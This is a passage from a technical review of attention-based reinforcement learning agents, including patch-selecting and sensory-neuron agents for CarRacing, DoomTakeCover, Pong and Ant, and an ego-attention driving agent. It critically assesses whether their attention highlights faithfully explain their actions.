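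Tang and colleagues used CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. It maintains a normal distribution over all 3,667 parameters, with a mean $m$, a step size $\sigma$ and a covariance matrix $C$. Each generation goes as follows:

1. CMA-ES draws 256 candidate agents $\theta_i=m+\sigma y_i$, where $y_i$ comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance $C$.
2. Each candidate plays 16 episodes of the driving game CarRacing, or 5 of the shooting game DoomTakeCover. Its average score is its fitness.
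3. CMA-ES ranks the candidates and moves $m$ to a weighted average of the better ones.
4. It adjusts $C$ and $\sigma$ so that the next generation varies more in the directions where the good candidates lay, and less in others.

Tang and colleagues started with $\sigma=0.1$ and left the other settings of a standard program at their defaults. The evolutionary method uses only the candidates' scores, so it doesn't matter that the selection of patches changes abruptly.

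This is feasible because the agent has only 3,667 parameters, so $C$ has about 6.7 million distinct entries. With the 445,955 parameters of a conventional network that Tang and colleagues used as a baseline, it would have almost 100 billion. Training still takes many episodes. Pinto and Tavares (2025), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects*, report that the original training ran for 2,000 generations, which for CarRacing comes to about 8.2 million episodes.

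Evolution selects agents only by their total score, so an agent may pick patches that make no sense to a person or that its controller ignores.

### Self-attention as an indirect encoding

Most training methods search for every weight of a network separately, which is called a direct encoding in neuroevolution. An indirect encoding searches for a smaller set of parameters, the genotype, from which a fixed rule generates the weights of a larger network, the phenotype. HyperNEAT, an older method, uses a small network to compute the weight of each connection in the large one from the connection's location. Compressed Network Search stores a weight matrix as a few cosine coefficients, much as JPEG stores a picture. Such a rule can produce only some of the possible networks, so an indirect encoding works well only if good networks are among them.

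Tang and colleagues argue that self-attention is an encoding of this kind. The 1,184 parameters of the key and query layers generate a matrix with 279,841 entries. With $n$ patches the matrix has $n^2$ entries, while the number of parameters depends only on the size of one patch and the length of the keys. The matrix also changes with every frame, unlike the weights that HyperNEAT generates. If the agent used $XX^T$ without learned layers, an entry would be large when two patches resemble each other. The learned layers let evolution determine which relations between patches matter.

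The analogy is looser for this agent than for a full transformer. The agent uses only the 529 column sums of $A$, and never uses $A$ as the weights of a layer. The scores before the softmax are also far from independent, since they all come from keys and queries of four numbers. The agent has 3,667 parameters. The world-model architecture that Tang and colleagues compare it with has 4,733,485, or 1,291 times as many, but their conventional baseline has only 122 times as many. Their claim that the agent has at least 1,000 times fewer parameters than existing methods is therefore true of the first but not the second. A small network also isn't necessarily a readable one, and nobody can tell from this agent's parameters how it will steer.

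### Scores on the two games

In CarRacing, the agent sees a randomly generated track from above and controls steering, acceleration and braking. It loses 0.1 points per step and gains $1000/n$ for each of the $n$ track tiles it visits. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. In DoomTakeCover, monsters throw fireballs across a room, and the agent can move left, move right or stand still. It gets one point for every step it survives, up to 2,100. Over 100 episodes, an agent must average more than 900 points to solve CarRacing and more than 750 to solve DoomTakeCover.

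| Method | CarRacing | DoomTakeCover |
|---|---|---|
| Ten patches | 914 ± 15 | 1,125 ± 589 |
| World model | 906 ± 21 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| Genetic algorithm | 903 ± 73 | – |
| Deep Innovation Protection | – | 824 ± 492 |
| PPO | 865 ± 159 | – |

Ha and Schmidhuber's world model learns to compress frames into a short code and predict the next code, and a small controller uses the output to choose actions. Risi and Stanley's genetic algorithm evolves all parts of the same architecture together, and their Deep Innovation Protection also preserves diversity among the candidates. PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is a common gradient-based method. Figures after ± are standard deviations over 100 test episodes.

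The DoomTakeCover results are too weak to support Tang and colleagues' claim that their agent outperformed the existing methods. With standard deviations above 500, each average has a standard error of nearly 60 points, so the agent's 33-point lead over the world model could easily be chance. Its 8-point lead on CarRacing is larger than the noise between test episodes, but another training run could reverse it. The programmer kachayev's *car-racing-attention-agent*, an unreviewed reimplementation with the same settings, scored 903 ± 12 after four days on 32 processors. The table does show that an agent can play both games about as well as much larger networks when its controller receives only ten positions.

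The highlighted patches look plausible. In CarRacing they lie mostly along the edges of the road and move to a turn before the car steers into it. More of them are on the left, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the car driving counter-clockwise around a closed loop. In DoomTakeCover they mark fireballs, monsters and, near a corner of the room, the wall.

Tang and colleagues also sorted the patches from 20 test episodes by importance. The most important contained fire or the red and white markers at turns. Patches around the top 5 percent mark contained wall texture or road edges, and those near zero were almost featureless. But the controller receives the positions of only the top ten of 529 patches, or 1.9 percent. In a typical frame, a patch at the 5 percent mark would rank about 26th, so the controller would not receive its position.

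### What happened when the scenery changed

Tang and colleagues then tested the trained agents in altered scenes without retraining them. For CarRacing, they randomly shifted the colours of the road and grass by up to 0.2 on a scale of 0 to 1, put a black bar down each side of the window, or placed a red blob at a fixed position relative to the car. For DoomTakeCover, they raised the walls, changed the floor texture, or added a blue patch with text near the top of the screen.

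| Scene | Ten patches | World model | Genetic algorithm | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarRacing, original | 914 ± 15 | 901 ± 37 | 859 ± 79 | 865 ± 159 |
| Changed colours | 866 ± 112 | 655 ± 353 | 442 ± 362 | 505 ± 464 |
| Side bars | 900 ± 35 | 166 ± 137 | 675 ± 254 | 615 ± 217 |
| Red blob | 898 ± 53 | 446 ± 299 | 833 ± 135 | 855 ± 172 |
| DoomTakeCover, original | 1,125 ± 589 | 959 ± 564 | – | – |
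| Higher walls | 934 ± 560 | 243 ± 104 | – | – |
| Floor texture | 1,120 ± 613 | 218 ± 69 | – | – |
| Floating text | 1,035 ± 627 | 240 ± 63 | – | – |

The patch agent's score fell little in most of these scenes. Its largest drop was 17 percent, with the higher walls. With changed colours its average fell by only 5 percent, but the standard deviation rose from 15 to 112, so some episodes must have gone badly. Tang and colleagues overstate the contrast with the baselines when they say that the baselines fail, because the red blob barely affected the genetic algorithm and PPO.

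These tests are only indirect evidence about the highlight. If the agent ignores scenery outside the selected patches, its score should hold up when a blob or a floating sign is added, and it did. But the published results include only scores, not how often the ten patches or the action changed. The colour test is even less direct because it also alters the pixels inside the selected patches. Tang and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose changes that suit an attention-based agent and did not alter the objects of interest.

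The agent failed under other changes. When Tang and colleagues drew a second lane beside the real one, in a slightly different colour, the patches moved to the false lane and the car crossed over to drive on it. The controller could not detect the difference in colour because it receives only the patches' positions. When a video of a cat replaced the grass, the patches settled on the cat's white belly and the car stopped.

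### Steering by the patches that are missing

When random noise replaced the grass, the trained agent failed, scoring −58 ± 12 with all its patches on the noise and none on the road. Tang and colleagues then evolved new agents from scratch in this environment. With ten patches, the new agent got around the track with a mediocre score of 577 ± 243, although its patches were still only on the noise. In *Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Tang and Ha (2020) suggest that it estimates where the lane is from the number of selected patches to the left and right.

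Selecting fewer patches did not make the agent attend to the road. It scored 452 ± 210 with five patches and 660 ± 259 with 20. This fits the explanation, since more patches scattered over the noise outline the gap between them better.

The voting formula offers a reason why evolution found no way to select the road. Within one frame, the importance of a patch with pixel values $x$ is

$$v(x)=\sum_i \frac{\exp(k_i\cdot q(x)/\sqrt{147})}{Z_i},$$

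where $k_i$ is the key of patch $i$, $q(x)$ is the query computed from $x$, and $Z_i$ is the sum that normalizes row $i$. The query is a linear function of the pixels, and the exponential of a linear function is convex, so $v$ is convex too. If the pixels of one patch are a weighted average of those of several others, its importance can't exceed the same weighted average of theirs.

A plain road patch is dark grey, roughly the average of many patches of noise and a few from the black instrument panel below the track. Its importance should therefore be no more than about average, which is rarely enough to put it in the top ten. The problem is smaller on grass, because a patch with a sharp edge across it isn't an average of plain patches. Pinto and Tavares make the related point about their own design that purely linear layers can't pick out mid-range values, such as greys.

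In the noise environment, the agent steers by the gap that the road leaves among the selected patches, and the contents of those patches don't matter. The highlight suggests almost the reverse, because a person who sees ten white squares on the noise would conclude that the agent uses the noise and ignores the road. Nobody has measured whether the agent trained on grass also uses gaps in this way.

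### What ten positions guarantee

The action at step $t$ can be written as

$$a_t=g(p_1,\dots,p_{10},h_{t-1}),$$

where $p_1$ to $p_{10}$ are the selected positions in order of importance and $h_{t-1}$ is the state of the LSTM after the previous step. This gives an exact guarantee. Someone could repaint the entire frame, and as long as the same ten patches came out on top in the same order, the action would be identical. Soft attention allows no such statement. There are also only $529\times528\times\dots\times520$ possible selections, so a frame of 27,648 colour values can pass at most about 90 bits to the controller. The patches have exact edges as well because, unlike in Mott's agent, no earlier layer has mixed the pixels.

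The guarantee that the agent "makes decisions solely on these patches, ignoring the rest", as Tang and Ha write, covers only the controller, because the discarded patches also vote on which ten are selected. Suppose each grass patch gives 0.010 of its vote to patch A and 0.006 to patch B, while each road patch gives 0.004 to A and 0.012 to B. With 400 grass patches and 100 road patches, A gets 4.4 votes and B gets 3.6. If 200 of the grass patches turn into road, A drops to 3.2 and B rises to 4.8. The agent may then select B instead of A and steer differently, although neither A nor B has changed and none of the changed patches needs to be highlighted.

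This also complicates the two simple tests of faithfulness. If an experimenter keeps the ten selected patches and blanks out everything else, the votes change, and the agent may select a different set of ten. If the experimenter blanks out one selected patch, the eleventh-ranked patch usually takes its place, so a change in the action could come from losing the old patch or gaining the new one. A cleaner test would change one of the ten positions after selection, before it reaches the controller, and record what happens to the action. The controller has only 20 inputs, so this test would take little compute, but Tang and colleagues don't report one.

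Without it, the ten patches are only an upper limit on what the controller used from the current frame, since it may ignore some of the positions it receives. In DoomTakeCover, for example, the agent often selects patches on the instrument panel, especially on the portrait in the middle. Tang and colleagues suspect that the controller uses them as anchors for estimating its distance to the fireballs.

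This explanation has a weakness, because the portrait never moves. If the agent selects it in every frame, its coordinates are constants, which the controller could have stored in its own parameters. The portrait may be selected only to make up the number, since the agent has to select ten patches even when few fireballs are in view. Its selection could still give the controller some information, because it means that fewer than ten other patches ranked above it. In both cases the controller doesn't use what the portrait shows, although a white square on a face suggests that it does.

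Experiments in kachayev's reimplementation raise a broader doubt. kachayev froze the controller that Tang and colleagues published and evolved a new selection from scratch, with keys and queries of two numbers instead of four. The best candidate in the first generation, whose selection weights were still random, scored 736, and the best after ten generations scored 845. In the reverse experiment, kachayev kept the published selection and evolved a new controller, which seemed to get stuck at about 888 after more than 175 generations.

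So a range of selection rules may work with the same controller. If these rules select different objects, a highlighted object was useful to this agent but not necessarily required by the task. The evidence is thin, because these are single runs and the score of the best of 256 candidates is partly due to luck. Random layers may also tend to select the same high-contrast patches as the evolved ones, and kachayev doesn't compare the two sets of patches.

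As in Mott's agent, the action can also depend on earlier frames through memory. For CarRacing, kachayev tried replacing the network with one that has no memory and receives the selected positions from the last two frames. It scored about 801 after 37 generations, which is below the threshold for solving the game, and training was somewhat unstable. But without memory, two highlighted frames show every position that the action depended on, which makes the agent considerably easier to check.

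### Proto-objects instead of patches

A square patch often cuts an object in half or contains parts of several. Pinto and Tavares replaced the patches with proto-objects, which are connected regions of similar colour that may or may not correspond to real objects. Their agent forms them in three steps:

1. A convolution with three filters, each one pixel in size, mixes the colour channels, and the agent adds the original image to the result. The added image gives evolution a reasonable segmentation to start from.
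2. The agent rounds each channel to one bit, which leaves at most eight colours.
3. It groups connected pixels of the same colour into regions and drops any region that is only one pixel wide or tall.

Eleven numbers describe each region: its colour, centre of mass and area, the width, height and area of its bounding box, its aspect ratio, and how much of the box it fills. The self-attention vote runs over these regions instead of patches. Pinto and Tavares put a small adjustable nonlinearity before and after the key and query layers so that the vote can also favour middle values. In the basic version, only the winning region's centre of mass goes to the LSTM.

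This agent has 1,406 parameters, 62 percent fewer than the patch agent. The colour filters account for 12, the attention for 63, the LSTM for 1,280 and the output layer for 51. CarRacing frames produced 12.6 regions on average and DoomTakeCover frames 10.7, compared with 529 patches for the patch agent.

For the comparison, Pinto and Tavares retrained the patch agent with half the generations, half the population and half the episodes per candidate, an eighth of the training they attribute to the original. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals over 400 test runs.

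| Agent | CarRacing | DoomTakeCover |
|---|---|---|
| Patches, 10 selected | 888.69 ± 5.84 | 959.27 ± 58.85 |
| Proto-objects, 1 selected | 910.39 ± 1.28 | 930.68 ± 57.19 |
| Proto-objects, 10 selected | – | 1,192.82 ± 75.26 |

The version that selects ten proto-objects also has longer keys and larger colour filters, so its lead can't be attributed to the number of regions alone. It has 2,671 parameters in total. Training on CarRacing took 36.5 hours on a CPU for the basic version and 97 hours on a GPU for the patch agent.

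One highlighted region is much easier to read than ten squares, but its meaning isn't always obvious. In CarRacing, the agent selects the smaller of the grass areas on either side of the road, because that area is usually on the side the car must turn towards. The road isn't highlighted, even though its course determines the shape of the grass area and so the position of its centre. Regions that aren't selected still vote, and Pinto and Tavares suggest that the red corner markings can strengthen the vote for the grass beside them.

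Selecting a single region also makes the controller rely more on memory. It receives only one position per step and has to remember the rest, so a single highlighted frame shows less of what the agent is using. When there are several kinds of objects, the position also doesn't identify which kind was selected. Pinto and Tavares believe that the selection and the controller solve this by evolving an implicit convention that the selected region is always of the same kind.

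In DoomTakeCover, the fireballs disappear from the intermediate picture when the agent rounds the image to eight colours, so the basic version can't be reacting to them. It selects the monster furthest to the right and moves rhythmically from side to side, which works because the monsters aim at where the player is standing. Its score does not differ significantly from that of the retrained patch agent ($p=0.414$).

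This casts doubt on the most appealing highlight in the original work, the white squares on approaching fireballs. Pinto and Tavares suggest that the patch agent's LSTM may also rely mainly on a regular movement and ignore the fireballs' coordinates. Equal scores don't prove this, since two agents can survive equally long by different means, and Pinto and Tavares's own version with ten selected regions seems to react to fireballs more. Shifting the fireballs' coordinates before they reach the patch agent's controller, then checking whether its movements change, would settle the matter.

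## An agent whose sensors are separate networks: Tang and Ha, 2021

The patch-selecting agent's controller works only with screen positions. A year later, two of that agent's three designers built one that gets no information about the position or order of its inputs. In *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, Tang and Ha (2021) give each component of the observation to its own copy of one small network, which they call a sensory neuron. An attention step pools the copies' outputs into a code of constant size, and the policy acts on that code. Tang and Ha wanted an agent that keeps working when someone shuffles its inputs or adds useless ones. Qing and colleagues nevertheless list the design in their survey of explainable reinforcement learning as a way to focus on particular components of the state, and it does produce weights for every sensor.

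### One small network, copied for every sensor

The simplest task is cart-pole swing-up, in which a cart moves sideways to swing a pole upright and keep it there. The agent observes five numbers: the cart's position and velocity, the cosine and sine of the pole's angle, and the pole's angular velocity. Each number goes to a separate sensory neuron. In the screen games, each neuron receives a 6-by-6-pixel patch of the last four frames, in greyscale. All of an agent's neurons share parameters.

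Neuron $i$ computes a key from its own component $o_t[i]$ and the agent's previous action $a_{t-1}$, and a value from the component alone. With the keys and values stacked as the rows of $K$ and $V$, the code is

$$m_t=\sigma\!\left(\frac{(QW_q)(KW_k)^T}{\sqrt{d_q}}\right)VW_v,\qquad K_i=f_k(o_t[i],a_{t-1}),\quad V_i=f_v(o_t[i]).$$

The function $\sigma$ is either softmax or tanh, and tanh maps each score to a number between −1 and 1. $Q$ is a table of queries that stays fixed after training, whereas Mott's agent computes new queries from its memory at every step. Each query produces one row of the code.

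Because the inputs arrive in no known order, a neuron has to identify its signal from how it behaves. In the two control tasks, $f_k$ is therefore an LSTM with a memory of earlier readings. The previous action also helps, because many of a legged robot's readings have the same range and change in similar patterns but respond differently to a given motor command. In the screen games, $f_k$ has no LSTM and uses the differences between the four frames instead.

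| Task | Sensors | Queries | $\sigma$ | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 5 numbers | 16 | tanh | evolution |
| Ant | 28 numbers | 32 | tanh | evolution or imitation |
| Pong | 196 patches | 400 | softmax | imitation |
| CarRacing | 256 patches | 1,024 | softmax | evolution |

Evolution here means evolution strategies such as CMA-ES, which trained the patch-selecting agent. Imitation, or behaviour cloning, means training the network by gradient descent to reproduce the outputs of an already trained agent.

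### Why the order of the inputs doesn't matter

A function $f$ is permutation invariant if reordering its inputs never changes its output, so that $f(x[s])=f(x)$ for every reordering $s$. Let $A_{ji}$ be the weight that query $j$ gives to sensor $i$, and $v_i$ the sensor's value after multiplication by $W_v$. Row $j$ of the code is then

$$m_t[j]=\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_{ji}\,v_i.$$

Swapping two sensors only swaps two terms of this sum, so the result stays the same. If their weights are 0.5 and −0.2 and their values are 3 and 1, the result is 1.3 in either order. The denominator of a softmax weight is also a sum over all sensors, so the order doesn't affect it either. Nothing else depends on a sensor's place in the list, because the neurons share their parameters. An extra sensor adds a term to each sum but doesn't change the number of queries, which determines the size of the code.

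Permutation invariance doesn't require attention. Pedersen and Risi (2022), in *Minimal Neural Network Models for Permutation Invariant Agents*, give two conditions for it: training must not tie any parameter to a particular input, and the network must reduce its inputs to a representation that doesn't grow with their number. Their agents average the outputs of identical recurrent units and still cope with rapid shuffling of the inputs in simple control tasks. These agents have no attention weights to display, because every unit counts equally in the average.

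### Shuffled, duplicated and noisy sensors

Tang and Ha evolved the cart-pole agent with its five inputs in a fixed order, then tested it without further training. The table gives averages and standard deviations over 1,000 episodes.

| Agent | 5 inputs | 5 shuffled | 5 inputs, each twice | 5 inputs and 5 of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, trained on 5 | 593 ± 433 | 38 ± 120 | – | – |
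| Conventional, trained on 10 | – | – | 593 ± 433 | 137 ± 242 |
| Sensory neurons | 472 ± 426 | 471 ± 426 | 471 ± 425 | 461 ± 410 |

The sensory-neuron agent scores lower than the conventional one in the original task, which Tang and Ha attribute to the time it needs to identify its signals in each episode. Shuffling the inputs doesn't lower its score, which follows from the formula. The result with duplicated inputs does too, because tanh weights don't have to sum to one. Duplicating the inputs to make ten therefore doubles the code, and Tang and Ha multiplied it by 0.5 to compensate.

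The noise result seems to be the one that bears on attention. Ha and Tang (2021), in *Permutation-Invariant Neural Networks for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar demonstration with ten noise channels and conclude that the agent can "attend only to channels it deems useful". The scores don't establish this, because the noise in the measured test was small, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Even if all five noise channels had the largest possible weight of 1, after the multiplication by 0.5 they would together add noise with a standard deviation of only about 0.11 to each entry of the code, whereas the cosine of the pole's angle is close to 1 when the pole is upright. An agent that gave noise and signal equal weight might therefore also have scored well. Publishing the weights of the noise channels would have shown whether the agent ignored them.

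In the Ant task, a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints has to walk forward as fast as possible. A conventional agent scored 2,700 ± 28 with its inputs in their usual order and 232 ± 112 after Tang and Ha shuffled them. The evolved sensory-neuron agent scored 2,576 ± 75 with shuffled inputs. An agent with the same architecture as the evolved one, but trained to imitate the conventional agent, scored 2,034 ± 948, while a larger imitator scored 2,579 ± 457.

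Tang and Ha also reshuffled the inputs during an episode:

| Reshuffled every | Cart-pole | Ant | Pong | CarRacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | 107 ± 146 | 2,053 ± 225 | −20 ± 1 | 732 ± 161 |
| 100 steps | 242 ± 254 | 2,406 ± 178 | −10 ± 12 | 768 ± 167 |
| 500 steps | 407 ± 380 | 2,548 ± 87 | 18 ± 9 | 805 ± 158 |
| Never | 472 ± 426 | 2,576 ± 75 | 21 ± 0 | 801 ± 147 |

Reshuffling lowers the score in the control tasks because each sensory neuron has a memory. The invariance is exact only if each neuron receives the same signal for the whole episode. After a reshuffle, an LSTM that has been receiving the cart's velocity may receive the pole's angle, while its memory is still of the velocity. The Pong agent uses a stack of four frames instead of an LSTM, so a reshuffle can disturb its memory for three steps at most. The paper doesn't explain why reshuffling lowers the score so much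 more in Pong than in CarRacing.

### Playing from a pile of patches

For Pong, Tang and Ha trained the agent to match the logits of a conventional agent trained with PPO. The 400-row code forms a 20 by 20 grid, which a convolutional network turns into an action. The agent consistently reached the maximum score of 21 when all patches were present but shuffled.

Since the layer accepts any number of inputs, Tang and Ha could also remove a random share of the patches during training. They then tested the agents with different shares missing, keeping the missing patches in the same places for a whole game. An agent trained and tested with 70 percent of the patches missing played about as well as the built-in opponent. One trained with 80 percent missing rarely won with the same share missing, but did fairly well when it received the whole screen, without further training.

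For CarRacing, Tang and Ha placed the sensory neurons in front of the patch-selecting agent and evolved the whole system. They then replaced the grass with four different pictures. The comparison includes NetRand, which randomly perturbs the input images during training.

| Agent | Original | KOF | Mt. Fuji | Ukiyoe | DS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch selection | 901 ± 54 | −81 ± 4 | −57 ± 38 | −107 ± 50 | −56 ± 23 |
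| NetRand | 480 ± 144 | 20 ± 84 | 356 ± 159 | 533 ± 111 | −27 ± 34 |
| NetRand and patch selection | 885 ± 64 | −51 ± 14 | 709 ± 94 | 656 ± 131 | 122 ± 134 |
| Sensory neurons and patch selection | 801 ± 147 | 646 ± 189 | 503 ± 152 | 661 ± 140 | 171 ± 146 |

The agent lost less than a fifth of its score on KOF and Ukiyoe, 37 percent on Mt. Fuji, and 79 percent on DS. Tang and Ha describe the drops as mild in most scenes, which fits KOF and Ukiyoe better than the other two. The agent was still far more robust than one that used patch selection alone, and it was the only agent that could drive on KOF.

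Tang and Ha suspect that the layer has learned to remove irrelevant information from the scene. Part of the effect may have a simpler cause, because the keys contain only differences between frames. Where the background stays still, those differences are zero, so all such patches have the same key and get the same weight, whatever they show. The published tests don't separate this cause from anything the agent learned about relevance.

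Frame differences also had a side effect. An early version of the car jittered from left to right even on straight road, perhaps because swerving makes the road's edges move and so produces informative differences. Tang and Ha smoothed the behaviour by blending each new code with the previous one:

$$m_t \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,m_t+\alpha\,m_{t-1}.$$

A small network computes $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, from the previous action and the state of the controller's LSTM.

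### What the attention matrix shows about each sensor

The agent has no single importance score per sensor. In cart-pole, 16 queries give 80 weights for five sensors, and the weights can be negative. They could nevertheless support an exact account of each action, although the paper doesn't give one. The values are the raw readings, and a linear layer with coefficients $u_j$ and a constant $b$ turns the code into the force on the cart:

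$$a_t=b+\sum_j u_j\,m_t[j]=b+\sum_i\Big(\sum_j u_jA_{ji}\Big)o_t[i].$$

The sum in brackets is the net weight of sensor $i$. Without it, single entries of the matrix can be misleading. For example, if two queries both give the cart's velocity a weight of 0.9, but the output layer multiplies their rows by 0.5 and −0.5, the two contributions cancel.

Even the net weight covers only the current reading. In the control tasks, earlier readings can also affect the action through the LSTM, which sets the weight. Suppose the velocity is 0.5 at some moment in two episodes, but its net weight is 0.9 in one and 0.2 in the other because the earlier readings differed. The matrix shows both weights but not the earlier readings that caused the difference.

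In the formula, neurons don't attend to each other's inputs, although Ha and Tang write that each neuron identifies its signal "by paying attention to the inputs received by the other sensory neurons". A key depends only on the neuron's own input and the previous action, so with tanh, one sensor's weight can reflect the other sensors only through that action. With softmax, the sensors also compete for a fixed total weight.

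To find out what the cart-pole code contains, Tang and Ha tried to recover the five readings from it by linear regression. The regression explained 0.63 of the variance in the cosine of the angle, 0.62 in the cart's velocity, 0.55 in the angular velocity, 0.35 in the position and 0.23 in the sine. These figures measure what information reaches the code on average and don't show what the output layer uses for a particular action.

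The paper shows an attention picture for only one screen game, CarRacing. For each of the 1,024 queries, Tang and Ha highlight the patch with the largest weight. Many queries share the same patch, so only 10 to 20 patches are highlighted at each step. These lie mostly on the edges of the road, which Tang and Ha call intuitive and critical to the task.

The picture is plausible, but it leaves out most of the matrix. A query's winning patch looks the same whether it has 99 percent of the weight or, if the weights are nearly uniform, little more than 1 in 256. A patch that wins 500 queries also looks the same as a patch that wins one. The picture doesn't show $\alpha$ either. If $\alpha$ stays at 0.8, only a fifth of the code comes from the current frame and the rest comes from earlier frames.

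A highlighted patch also affects the steering only indirectly. The patch selector that follows the sensory neurons still picks ten positions, but from a 32 by 32 grid of codes, each of which blends all 256 patches. The earlier agent's exact guarantee, that its controller receives only ten places on the screen, therefore now applies to the grid of codes and not to the screen.

Tang and Ha note that the highlighted places stay the same when they shuffle the patches. This follows from the formula, since a weight depends on a patch's content and moves with it, so it isn't further evidence that the highlight is faithful. The invariance also makes the picture misleading in one respect, because a person who sees bright squares along the left edge of the road will assume that the agent knows they are on the left. The code would be identical if the same patches lay anywhere else, so the agent has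 to infer the road's course from the patches' content, such as the slant and movement of an edge.

The design would suit the remove test unusually well, because the removed pixels don't need to be replaced with anything. An experimenter can drop the highlighted patches in one run and an equal number of others in a second, then compare the actions. For agents trained with missing patches, like those for Pong, the gaps would also resemble the training input. The occlusion tests in the paper removed patches at random, regardless of their weights, so they measure robustness to missing input but don't test the highlight.

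### A nonlinear version that trains faster

Muzaffar, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Sensory Neurons*, kept the architecture and changed how the keys enter the attention step. They replace $K$ by

$$K'=K^2+2K+Q\,|1+K|.$$

This increases the cart-pole agent's parameter count from 913 to 998. The table compares the two versions' scores at the point where the new version had converged, and the number of iterations each version needed to converge.

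| Task | Original, same point | Nonlinear | Iterations, original | Iterations, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 265 ± 264 | 512 ± 419 | 14,000 | 5,000 |
| Ant | 327 ± 35 | 2,582 ± 49 | 15,000 | 5,000 |
| CarRacing | 383 ± 184 | 827 ± 34 | 4,000 | 700 |
| Pong | −21 ± 2 | 21 ± 0 | 90,000 | 9,000 |

The large gaps in score show faster learning, not a better final agent. The nonlinear scores are close to the 472, 2,576, 801 and 21 that Tang and Ha report for the fully trained originals. The ± figures again show variation across test episodes only, not across repeated training runs.

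Muzaffar and colleagues write that the new weights emphasize the most relevant parts of the input, but they publish no attention maps and don't test whether removing a highly weighted sensor changes the action. The formula probably makes the weights harder to interpret, because two sensors with very different keys can get identical weights. Since $K^2+2K=(1+K)^2-1$, the result depends only on how far $K$ is from −1, so key entries of 0.5 and −2.5 give the same result.

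In *Scalable Machines with Intrinsic Higher Mental-State Dynamics*, Adeel and Bilal (2026) use closely related formulas, modelled on neurons in the cortex, to adjust queries, keys and values to one another before attention. They also report faster learning, including on reinforcement learning tasks. Their system selects relevant information before it computes any attention weights, so a map of those weights would not show that selection. In one version, a simple network replaces the attention step entirely.

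## Attention to other vehicles and pedestrians

An attention weight on an image patch doesn't show which object the agent reacted to, because one patch can contain parts of several objects. Many driving agents avoid this problem because their input is a list of vehicles instead of a picture. In *Social Attention for Autonomous Decision-Making in Dense Traffic*, Leurent and Mercat (2019) built such an agent to cross a busy intersection. Each of its attention weights belongs to one whole vehicle. They show the weights as lines from the agent's own car, called the ego-vehicle, to the other vehicles, with thicker lines for larger weights.

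### One query from the ego-vehicle

Seven numbers describe each vehicle: two for its position, two for its velocity, the cosine and sine of its heading, and a marker that the vehicle is present. A small encoder turns each vehicle's numbers into a vector $e_i$ without using any other vehicle's numbers. The same encoder processes the numbers for the ego-vehicle, which has index 0.

The agent has two attention heads. In each head, only the ego-vehicle's vector produces a query $q_0$, while all vehicles, including the ego-vehicle, produce a key $k_i$ of 32 numbers and a value $v_i$:

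$$\alpha_i=\frac{\exp(q_0\cdot k_i/\sqrt{32})}{\sum_j \exp(q_0\cdot k_j/\sqrt{32})},\qquad z=\sum_i\alpha_i v_i.$$

Leurent and Mercat call this ego-attention. In ordinary self-attention every element sends a query, which gives a whole matrix of weights. Here each head gives just one weight per vehicle. A linear layer $W$ combines the outputs of the two heads, and the agent adds the result to the ego-vehicle's own vector:

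$$x=e_0+W\,[z^1;z^2].$$

A decoder turns $x$ into three action values, one each for driving slower, keeping the same speed and driving faster. The agent takes the action with the highest value. The order of the list doesn't affect the result, for the same reason as in Tang and Ha's agent.

### Deleting one vehicle from the sum

Suppose that the ego-vehicle and two others, A and B, have scaled scores of 0, 2 and 1 in one head, which give weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, and that their values are the single numbers 1, 4 and 5. The table shows what happens when A or B disappears from the list.

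| | All three | Without A | Without B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of ego-vehicle | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Weight of A | 0.67 | – | 0.88 |
| Weight of B | 0.24 | 0.73 | – |
| Output $z$ | 3.97 | 3.92 | 3.64 |

Deleting A, which has by far the largest weight, changes the output by only 0.05, while deleting B changes it by 0.33. A's deletion has little effect because the softmax redistributes its weight to the remaining vehicles, whose weighted average happens to be close to A's value. Something similar could happen on the road if two cars approach side by side and either one alone is reason enough to brake.

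In general, deleting vehicle $j$ changes the output of the head by

$$\Delta z=\frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}\,(z-v_j).$$

A vehicle with a weight of 0.01 can therefore shift the output by only about 1 percent of the distance between its value and the blend. This makes a thin line more informative than a thick one, because deleting a vehicle whose weight is close to zero in both heads will hardly change what the decoder receives, while deleting one with a large weight may or may not change it.

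### Which routes the weights cover

This formula holds because the ego-attention encoder never mixes vehicles, so $v_i$ contains information only about vehicle $i$. In Mott's agent, the convolutional layers do mix objects, so a cell may be bright because of any object in its window. The ego-attention network also has no memory, so what it uses about other vehicles must come from the current list and pass through the two weighted sums.

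The term $e_0$ in the formula for $x$ is a residual connection that carries the ego-vehicle's position, speed and heading to the decoder in full, whatever the attention weights are. Only the ego-vehicle's data has this bypass. Its weight of 0.09 in the example therefore doesn't mean that the agent's own speed matters little.

### The intersection experiment

Leurent and Mercat tested the agent in a simulated four-way intersection with up to 15 vehicles in view, including its own. The agent controls only its acceleration, while a separate controller steers it through a left turn. It earns a reward of 1 for driving at maximum speed, −5 for a collision, and 0 otherwise. The other cars predict one another's positions three seconds ahead, and if two are about to collide, the one without priority brakes.

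They compared three agents of about equal size, all trained as Deep Q-Networks with the same settings:

| Agent | Input | Parameters | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | List of 15 vehicles, padded with zeros | 30,000 | Accelerates and often crashes |
| Convolutional | 32 by 32 grid of 2-metre squares | 32,000 | Waits until the intersection is clear |
| Ego-attention | List of any length | 34,000 | Slows down, then uses gaps in the traffic |

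Leurent and Mercat trained each agent for 4,000 episodes and repeated the training with 120 random seeds. The fully connected agent learned to collect the reward for speed but not to use the information about other cars. The convolutional agent learned to brake, but became so cautious that Leurent and Mercat compare its behavior to the "freezing robot problem", in which a robot in a crowd finds no path safe enough and stops. The ego-attention agent earned clearly more reward than either.

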